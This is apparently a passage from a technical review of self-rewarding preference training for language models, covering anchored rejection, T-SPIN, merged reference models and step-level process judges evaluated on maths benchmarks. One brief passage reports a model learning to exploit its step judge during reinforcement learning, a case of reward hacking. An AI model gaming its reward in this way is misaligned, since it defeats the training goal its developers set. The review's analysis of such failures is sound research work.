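Both findings can be true if each factor stops mattering above some level. Pan's gaps may all have been wide enough already, while some of Pan's chosen answers may have been worse than what the model could write itself. In that case, better chosen answers would help, but wider gaps would not.

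A self-rewarding loop is in the reverse situation. Its chosen answer is the best of several by the current model, so it should already be at or above the model's usual level, but the score gap between chosen and rejected answers shrinks. Wang and colleagues measured a ninefold fall in this gap. Since scores run from 0 to 5, the average gap could have been at most 0.56 after the fall, and it must have been far lower. If Geng's threshold roughly carries over to a different judge and scoring prompt, the plain loop ended well below it, and restoring the gap should have helped more than improving the chosen answers. The ablation also found that restoring the gap helped more.

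A weaker source for the rejected answers isn't enough by itself, though. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to prefer its own answers over those of the 3-billion-parameter Llama, with no judge choosing among samples. The average over eight benchmarks rose only from 63.9 to 64.3, and it fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels. That model had already been trained extensively, so it may have had less to gain than M0. But the small effect suggests that much of anchored rejection's success comes from the judge's selection.

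### Are old answers the best ones to reject?

Other ways of choosing the rejected answer might work equally well without an old model. Xiao and colleagues found that pairing the best and worst answers from a larger pool doesn't reliably improve training. Llama-3-8B-Instruct did worse as they increased the pool from 5 answers to 200. When they instead took the chosen answer from the whole pool and the rejected one from a random five, performance improved as the pool grew, up to a point.

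The temporal experiments lack a control in which the current model writes all 21 answers and the algorithm pairs the best of them with the worst of five. If this control matched the full method, neither the old model nor the future one would be necessary. It would probably fall short after several rounds, since the anchor's advantage appeared only once M0 was out of date, but it would show how much of the result comes from sampling.

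Some evidence also favours rejecting the current model's answers. When Pan and colleagues made a tenth of their training data on-policy, with rejected answers written by the model in training, the length-controlled win rate rose from 34.5% to 39.4%. With low-quality chosen answers, it rose only from 25.8% to 27.7%. A mixture of old and current rejected answers might therefore do better than either alone. Anchored rejection already permits some mixing, because it uses the current model's worst answer whenever M0's worst doesn't score lower.

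Another approach is to drop pairs that are too similar. In Razin and colleagues' refusal experiments, this worked better than adding an ordinary fine-tuning term to the loss. Geng and colleagues also found that DPO did harm in their Qwen experiments. Training the Tülu model to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 32- or 14-billion one made it worse, and both the chosen and the rejected answers became less probable. They suspect that DPO was suppressing good behaviour, since even the rejected answers were much better than Tülu's own.

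Filtering takes less compute than generating more answers, but it can't make the two answers in a pair more different. If nearly all the pairs in the training loop have converged, filtering would leave little to train on.

### Old models in other roles

A separate group has used the initial model's answers as an anchor in self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), where the chosen answer always comes from the dataset and the rejected one from the current model. SPIN was one of Wang's baselines on Llama-3.1-8B, and it raised the win rate only from 5.96% to 6.83%. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, point out that SPIN loses its training signal if the model's answer becomes identical to the dataset's. Their method, T-SPIN, adds a second comparison. For a dataset answer $y$, a current answer $y'$ and an answer $y_0$ from the initial model, the loss is

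$$-\log\sigma\big(a[\log\pi_\theta(y)-\log\pi_\theta(y')]\big)-b\log\sigma\big(a[\log\pi_\theta(y')-\log\pi_\theta(y_0)]\big),$$

where $a$ sets the scale and $b$ the weight of the second comparison. (The prompt $x$ is omitted.) If $y'$ becomes identical to $y$, the first term is constant but the second still has a gradient.

The current answer is rejected in the first comparison, which lowers its probability, and chosen in the second, which raises it. When $b=1$ and the two gaps in log-probability are equal, these effects cancel, and training only raises the probability of the dataset answer and lowers that of the initial model's answer. As in anchored rejection, the anchor provides no information in the first round, because $y'$ and $y_0$ come from the same model.

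*Triplets Better Than Pairs* reports that T-SPIN gives better and steadier results than SPIN on two 7-billion-parameter models, which supports using a fixed anchor. But T-SPIN also removes the reference model, so the improvement can't be attributed to the anchor alone. T-SPIN also has no judge, so its second comparison treats the newer answer as better even when it is worse. This could reinforce a decline that Temporal Self-Rewarding's scoring step might catch.

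Old models can also serve as the reference rather than supply answers. In *TPMM-DPO*, Fu and Xue (2026) average the parameters of the models from all rounds so far, using learned weights, and the merged model becomes the reference for the next round. They trained Llama-3.2-3B for three rounds on its own answers, which they labeled with an outside reward model, and flipped some of the labels at random. GPT-4.1-nano compared the resulting answers with those of the initial fine-tuned model.

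| Win rate after round 3 (%) | No flips | 10% flipped | 30% flipped | 50% flipped | 70% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model as reference | 63.9 | 59.7 | 53.2 | 49.0 | 42.8 |
| Merged model as reference | 70.8 | 68.4 | 58.9 | 50.1 | 46.4 |

With 10% of labels flipped, ordinary iterative DPO peaked at 61.5% in the second round and then declined, while the merged reference kept improving. A simple average of the models reached 63.7%, so the learned weights contributed much of the gain. With 50% flipped, the labels contain no information, and neither method improved on the initial model.

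The merged reference probably helps because the margins measured against it still include some of the drift from earlier rounds. If each round uses the previous model as both its starting point and its reference, every margin starts the round at zero. Suppose earlier rounds have widened a margin by 10, and the merged reference lies about halfway between the initial model and the current one. The margin then starts near 5. With $\beta=0.1$, DPO's gradient weight starts at 0.38 instead of 0.50, so the model changes less where it has already changed a lot.

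This use of old models avoids the squeezing risk of anchored rejection, because the rejected answers still come from the current model. But it doesn't keep the two answers in a pair apart, so it addresses a different failure from the one Wang and colleagues measured. It is still unknown whether a merged reference would slow the drift when the model labels its own answers and repeats the same bias every round, because Fu and Xue took their labels from a separate reward model and added random errors.

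## Judging one reasoning step at a time

CREAM and Temporal Self-Rewarding both label whole answers. In a long solution, such a label doesn't show which step is wrong, so the model in Process-based Self-Rewarding compares individual steps. Zhang and colleagues designed the method for mathematics, where Yuan's original loop did worst.

Zhang and colleagues support judging individual steps with a test of GPT-4o on complex maths problems. The model's agreement with human judgments was 0.32 when it scored whole solutions and 0.88 when it compared two candidates for the next step. Its consistency with itself differed much less, at 0.72 for whole solutions and 0.84 for steps.

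The test changes both the amount of text being judged and the kind of verdict. Agreement may have risen because a step is easier to assess than a whole solution, or because picking the better of two is easier than giving a score. Comparing two whole solutions, or scoring single steps, would have separated these explanations. The agreement figures also may not be directly comparable, because random guessing would match a human preference between two steps half the time but a human score from 0 to 5 only about one time in six.

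The instructions also differed. For scoring, the team used Yuan's additive prompt, whose criteria never explicitly mention correctness. For comparing steps, they told the judge to consider "correctness and helpfulness".

### Where outside supervision enters

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, while an outcome reward model scores only the result. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a step's label records whether that step is correct, though a correct step may not mean the solution is heading towards the answer. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the main difficulty is getting reliable step labels without having people annotate everything.

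Zhang and colleagues started from human labels and passed them on through two other models:

1. They trained Qwen2.5-72B on PRM800K, a public dataset of human step labels, to mark a step as right or wrong.
2. A tree search produced many candidate steps for maths problems. At each point, the candidate that this process reward model rated most likely to be right and the one it rated least likely formed a pair.
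3. OpenAI's o1 model compared the two steps in both orders and explained its verdicts. The team kept a pair only if o1 gave the same verdict both times and agreed with the process reward model.

This produced 4,679 judging examples, and the team kept 500 of them for testing. The answering examples were 28,889 worked solutions that o1 had divided into numbered steps. The solutions came from NuminaMath, a public collection of maths problems.

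M0 is a base model from the Qwen2.5-Math series, with 7 or 72 billion parameters, and M1 is the same model after fine-tuning on both sets. On the 500 test pairs, fine-tuning raised the smaller model's accuracy from 57.2%, not far above guessing, to 92.8%, and the larger model's from 73.4% to 95.6%. The judge's ability therefore comes largely from distilling stronger teacher models. Only the rounds after M1 are self-rewarding, meaning that they use no new outside labels.

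Models in this family seem to need such teaching. In *Is PRM Necessary?*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025) prompted Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to find the first wrong step in solutions from ProcessBench, a human-annotated benchmark. On school-level problems, it accepted every correct solution but located the error in only 15.5% of the faulty ones.

### One step of a solution

Given a question and the steps accepted so far, the loop runs like this:

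1. The model writes six candidates for the next step.
2. It compares the candidates in pairs and explains each verdict.
3. Each candidate's score is the number of comparisons it wins.
4. The highest scorer becomes the chosen step and the lowest scorer the rejected one. The solution continues from the chosen step.
5. If all six scores are equal, the algorithm discards the previous step along with its pair and returns to that point.

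The process repeats until the solution is complete, so nearly every step supplies a preference pair.

In an invented example, a train covers 150 km in 2.5 hours, and the question is how long it needs for 240 km at the same speed. The first step already gives the speed, 60 km/h.

| Candidate for the second step | Preferred to | Wins |
|---|---|---|
| A. 240 ÷ 60 = 4, so it needs 4 hours | B, C, D, E, F | 5 |
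| B. Time is distance divided by speed | C, F | 2 |
| C. 240 × 60 = 14,400, so it needs 14,400 hours | none | 0 |
| D. 240 ÷ 60 = 6, so it needs 6 hours | B, C | 2 |
| E. The extra 90 km take 1.5 hours, so it needs 4 hours | B, C, D, F | 4 |
| F. 60 km/h is 1 km per minute | C, D | 2 |

The judge made one mistake here: it preferred D, which has a wrong result, to B, which is correct but unfinished. As a result, B beats F, F beats D, and D beats B. A and C still come first and last, so the training pair is correct. Counting wins protects the label from isolated errors like this one, but not from a consistent preference, such as one for steps that get further.

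The effect of the tie rule depends on whether the judge compares each pair of candidates once or in both orders, which the paper doesn't specify. If it compares each pair once and always picks a winner, the six candidates share 15 wins. Since 15 isn't divisible by six, the scores can never all be equal and the algorithm never backtracks. If it compares each pair in both orders, there are 30 comparisons, and a judge with complete position bias, which always picks the step shown first, would give every candidate five wins. The algorithm would then backtrack and discard that judge's labels.

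This takes a lot of computation. A nine-step solution needs 54 candidate steps and between 135 and 270 written comparisons, while Yuan's loop needs four answers and 12 scores per question. The procedure does not check the final answer.

### The step-wise loss

Let $h$ be the question together with the steps accepted so far, $s^+$ the chosen next step and $s^-$ the rejected one. Step-wise DPO uses the margin

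$$m=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s^-\mid h)}$$

and the usual loss, $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$. This is ordinary DPO with $h$ as the prompt.

The benefit comes from how the algorithm builds the pairs. Suppose a rejected solution has eight steps and its first error is in the sixth. If the chosen solution took a different route from the start, ordinary DPO lowers the probability of all eight steps, including the five good ones. When both candidates continue from the same five steps, DPO acts only on the sixth.

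However, two continuations of the same text can be very similar, and training on such pairs can make the chosen answer less probable, as it did in Razin and colleagues' experiments. In a pair such as A and D above, the similarity also isolates the error. Zhang and colleagues don't report the probabilities that would show which effect was stronger.

### Results over three rounds

The team trained M2, M3 and M4 on pairs from 400, 800 and 1,200 questions. For comparison, they ran a loop in which the model scored whole solutions. That loop started from a separate M1 with its own judging examples. The average covers six maths benchmarks.

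| Accuracy (%) | M1 | M2 | M3 | M4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **7B** average, whole solutions | 51.9 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B average, steps | 51.3 | 53.8 | 54.2 | 55.7 |
| 7B MATH, whole solutions | 69.0 | 69.4 | 70.0 | 70.2 |
| 7B MATH, steps | 69.5 | 69.7 | 72.2 | 73.3 |
| 7B GSM8K, whole solutions | 88.2 | 87.6 | 88.5 | 88.3 |
| 7B GSM8K, steps | 88.5 | 88.8 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| **72B** average, whole solutions | 57.1 | 58.7 | 58.5 | 55.8 |
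| 72B average, steps | 55.9 | 59.4 | 59.3 | 60.6 |
| 72B MATH, whole solutions | 76.4 | 76.1 | 75.8 | 76.1 |
| 72B MATH, steps | 75.6 | 76.4 | 76.4 | 76.6 |
| 72B GSM8K, whole solutions | 92.9 | 92.1 | 92.5 | 92.8 |
| 72B GSM8K, steps | 92.6 | 92.6 | 93.7 | 93.7 |

Judging steps scores much higher on average, but the averages give equal weight to benchmarks of very different sizes. One problem changes the score by 3.3 points on AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, and by 2.5 points on AMC 2023, which has 40, but by only 0.02 points on MATH.

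On the 7B model, about 60% of the gain in average score from judging steps comes from solving two more AIME problems and four more AMC problems. On the 72B model, about 80% comes from three more AIME problems and five more AMC problems. The whole-solution loop's apparent decline on the 72B model comes from one AIME problem and two AMC problems. Without these two benchmarks, judging steps gained 2.6 points on the 7B model and 1.3 on the 72B model, while the whole-solution loop gained 0.9 and 0.2. Judging steps still does better, but by one or two points instead of three to six.

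The best evidence is the 7B model's gain of 3.8 points on MATH. With 5,000 problems, each of the 7B model's scores has a standard error of about 0.65 points. The 72B model's gain of one point could be chance, and GSM8K scores hardly changed for either model.

The step-level loop probably also trained for more updates than the whole-solution loop. On MATH, the 7B models' solutions averaged 9.35 steps at M1, 8.03 at M2 and 6.43 at M3. If the training questions were similar, the three rounds produced around 18,000 step pairs. A loop that makes one pair per question would have produced at most 2,400. In batches of 32, that is about 560 updates for the step-level loop and 75 for the whole-solution loop, so part of the lead may come from the extra updates. Running the whole-solution loop on more questions would have tested this.

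Zhang and colleagues also do not report how accurate the judge that scored whole solutions was, though they did measure how accurately the step judge picks the better step.

### A judge that neither improved nor decayed

On the 500 test pairs, the 7B model's accuracy was 92.8% at M1, then 91.6%, 92.0% and 92.2%. The 72B model's stayed between 95.2% and 95.8%. The largest change is six pairs out of 500, about one standard error, so the accuracy is best described as flat. Zhang and colleagues instead see a dip followed by a recovery, which they attribute to the models' growing mathematical ability.

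That is good for stability, because after M1 the loop trains the model only on solving problems, which could easily have damaged its judgment. It also means that the gains came from a judge of fixed quality, with no sign of the mutual improvement that Yuan and colleagues had hoped for.

Accuracy above 90% probably overstates how good the training labels were. Each test pair contains the best and worst steps from a tree search, and the team kept only pairs on which two strong models agreed. During training, the judge compares six steps sampled from one model at a fairly low temperature, which makes them more alike. The test also treats the teachers' verdicts as correct, so it can't detect mistakes that the judge learned from them.

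If the judge is not going to improve, one option is to freeze it. *Grad2Reward* (2026) does this for open-ended tasks, using a fixed copy of the initial model as the judge and extracting a reward for each token from its verdict. But *AudioRSI* (2026), which trains models to reason about sound, reports that a judge that changes with the model gave a more effective reward than a frozen one, when combined with a check of the outcome.

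Zhang and colleagues also used the judge while solving test problems, by having the 72B model write six candidates for each step and keep the best. This search raised MATH accuracy from 76.0% to 79.1% for M1 and from 76.6% to 79.3% for M4. (The main results give 75.6% for M1 without the search.) The three rounds of training from M1 to M4 therefore improved accuracy by well under half as much as M1 gained by searching with its own judge. With the search, M4 was only 0.2 points better than M1.

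This looks like the sharpening that Huang and colleagues describe, since M1 could already identify the better steps. With the search, M4 did score 12.5 points higher than M1 on AMC, but that is a difference of only five problems.

### Fewer and longer steps

Training also changed how the models divide up their work. Multiplying the average number of steps by their average length, from the full tables in Zhang and colleagues, gives a rough total for each solution:

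| | Steps, M1 → M4 | Length of a step, M1 → M4 | Approximate total, M1 → M4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 7B | 9.35 → 5.21 | 62 → 113 | 576 → 589 |
| MATH, 72B | 8.41 → 5.54 | 61 → 97 | 513 → 535 |
| OlympiadBench, 7B | 11.75 → 6.14 | 104 → 143 | 1,221 → 876 |
| OlympiadBench, 72B | 10.21 → 5.75 | 95 → 135 | 974 → 774 |

On MATH, the models wrote about as much as before but in fewer steps. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the individual steps improved, and add that the judge's preferences contributed.

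The judge's preferences may explain most of it. Under the prompt, the judge must ignore length but pick the more helpful step, which is usually the one that gets further towards the answer. In the train example, A beats B because it finishes the calculation that B only introduces. The method doesn't limit the size of a step, so the model can win comparisons by putting more into each one.

If this continued, judging steps would gradually turn back into judging whole solutions. The 7B model got nearly halfway there in three rounds. A fixed limit on step length, or a separate rule for where a step ends, would prevent this.

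Longer steps are not necessarily worse. Splitting a solution at every blank line often separates an equation from the sentence that explains it, which makes both hard to judge. In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead taught models to divide their solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose. This reduced the number of steps in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's solutions from 9.6 to 6.0 without lowering its accuracy. Judges trained on the chunks by reinforcement learning scored 36.1 and 36.2 on ProcessBench with two ways of labelling steps, compared with 32.4 and 31.0 for judges trained on steps split at blank lines. But Xiong and colleagues fixed their rules for dividing a solution before training the judge, whereas in Zhang's loop the boundaries change with the reward.

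### Step labels from final answers

StepWiser replaces human step labels with final answers that a program can check. After each chunk of reasoning, the model completes the solution 16 times, and the share of correct final answers estimates the chance of success from that point. If 12 of 16 completions succeed before a chunk and only 6 of 16 succeed after it, the chunk was probably a mistake. Labels based on the change in this share worked better than labels that count a chunk as good whenever at least one completion succeeds. With the 7B model, the two kinds of change-based label gave ProcessBench scores of 60.5 and 61.9, and the simpler label gave 53.8.

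The judge also needs to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. When Xiong and colleagues removed the written reasoning, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9. It fell just as far when they stopped balancing good and bad chunks in the training data, because the judge approved chunks too readily. Zhang's pairwise comparisons avoid this bias toward approval because the judge has to choose one step in each pair over the other.

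Better step judgments then slightly improved the model that writes the solutions. Xiong and colleagues sampled solutions from their 7B model, kept only those with correct final answers and fine-tuned the model on a selection of them. The starting model averaged 60.1% on two maths tests. Selecting by final answer alone gave 60.9%, and using the judge to pick the best of the correct solutions gave 63.0%. This supports Zhang's claim that the steps contain information the final answer doesn't. However, the method isn't self-rewarding, because every label depends on a known answer. Labelling also took about 14 days on eight graphics processors.

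Letting the judge work out the step labels itself takes fewer resources. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the judge gives a verdict on every step and on the final answer, but only the verdict on the answer earns a reward. The idea is that the judge must follow the steps to judge the answer correctly. Xiong and colleagues' comparison suggests that this approach lowers performance. An earlier judge trained in a similar way scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 61.9 for their best single-verdict judge.

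*Self-Guided Process Reward Optimization with Redefined Step-wise Advantage for Process Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewards the model in training token by token, using the model's own implicit reward instead of a judge.

Feng and colleagues question whether step training is needed. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning without step labels, scored 83.5 and 83.7 on ProcessBench. The best process reward model in the comparison, which has 72 billion parameters, scored 78.3. Some of the lead may come from the long analyses the reasoning models write before answering, since the reward models score each step directly.

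Feng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B on final answers alone and tracked both its answer accuracy and its step judging. Both improved, and step judging often improved earlier. The accuracy of Zhang's judge stayed flat while the models' maths improved, but it started above 92%, so the test may have been too easy to show progress.

### A step judge with no labels

Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, removed both the human step labels and the known answers. They place a mark for right or wrong after each step of a solution and read off the probability that a language model gives to each mark. The score for the claim that step $j$ contains the first error is

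$$S(j)=\log p_j^-+\sum_{t<j}\log p_t^+,$$

where $p_t^+$ and $p_t^-$ are the probabilities of the two marks after step $t$. For a three-step solution whose steps have a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 of being right, the probability of a first error in step three is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.432. A solution with no errors has a probability of 0.288, and a first error in step two has 0.18, so the most plausible claim is that step three is wrong.

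The method scores many solutions together, so that the model can use earlier ones as examples, and then trains a step judge to find the labels with the highest joint score. At first, as with rewards for self-agreement, the score could become very high when every solution received the same label, right or wrong. The team needed a correction to prevent this.

With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as both the source of the scores and the starting point for the judge, the ProcessBench average rose from 37.2 for the prompted model to 48.4. That is far below the reasoning models' 83, yet the judge was useful for training. Gadetsky and colleagues used its step scores as the only reward in reinforcement learning and compared the results with a reward for correct final answers:

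| Average accuracy on three maths tests (%) | Reward for correct final answers | Unsupervised step judge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 43.2 | 47.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 52.6 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.7 | 48.6 |

The last figure comes from the final version of Qwen2.5-7B saved before the model learned to exploit the judge. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that step rewards give more feedback than a check of the answer but are easier to exploit if they are slightly wrong.

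Human labels made the problem worse. When the team trained the same judge on PRM800K's labels, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training collapsed within 50 iterations, while the run with the unsupervised judge finished without collapsing. Gadetsky and colleagues don't fully know why. Zhang's loop is probably less exposed because it trains on a fixed set of pairs in each round, so the model can't adapt to the judge until the next round.

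These results weaken the case for Zhang's elaborate seed data, but they don't show that a model can judge itself without it. Gadetsky's judge is a separate model, larger than any it was used to train, and it stays fixed during reinforcement learning.

### Comparison with checkable answers

Zhang and colleagues trained on NuminaMath questions, which come with worked solutions, so they could have built preference pairs by checking final answers. They did not compare step judging with that method, so their results show that it beats scoring whole solutions, but not that step judging is worth using where answers are known.

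Later comparisons suggest that rewards without known answers can work almost as well as checking the final answer. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewards a solution according to how many other samples reach the same answer. It then leaves the answer out of the update, so training changes only the reasoning before it. This is meant to prevent the collapse into a single repeated answer that majority voting can cause.

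Ye and colleagues' method averaged 43.25% across nine benchmarks on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 41.42% for majority voting and 43.90% for training with known answers. The three ranked in the same order on the two other models. For the methods that collapsed late in training, they used the version with the best validation score, so stability matters more than the table suggests when there is no labelled validation data.

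*SARL* (2026) rewards the structure of the reasoning without judging whether any of it is correct. Its average relative improvement in mathematics was 11.9%, compared with 11.1% for training on known answers. If a reward that ignores correctness does this well, matching the results of training on known answers isn't good evidence that a step judge is accurate.

The choice of model may be part of the explanation. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with *random* rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500, a subset of MATH, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One proposed reason is that the Qwen model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for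 Llama-3.1-8B. Other researchers point to details of the training algorithm or to the model's general strength, and the review considers the question open.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B is also the smaller of Zhang's two base models, and all six of their benchmarks include material from before its release. The problem is less serious for their results because their gains are measured from M1, which had already trained on nearly 29,000 worked solutions. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the instruction-tuned version of the model gained only marginally from the same rewards. The whole-solution loop is also a partial control, because it trained on the same kind of questions and gained only 1.2 points on MATH. A run with randomly chosen step pairs, or one on a Llama model, would be a more direct test.

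Step judgments can also supplement a check of the answer, as they do in Xiong's data selection and in *AudioRSI*. In *AudioRSI*, self-critique combined with outcome checks beat outcome checks alone, but it required 56 comparisons for every eight answers. But when Gadetsky and colleagues added known answers for a tenth of the training data to their step judge's reward, some scores rose and others fell.

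Self-judgment seems to be least reliable on problems too hard to check, where it is most needed. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B judge 64 of its own solutions to each competition problem and choose the best. This raised its AIME 2024 score from 86.7% with majority voting to 90.0%, a difference of one problem. On a hard problem from a Chinese olympiad, the model approved 55 of its 64 solutions, but only two of those were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 solutions to the same problem, of which ten were correct. A training loop that picked its chosen answer to this problem at random from the solutions QwQ-32B approved would have picked a wrong one 96% of the time.
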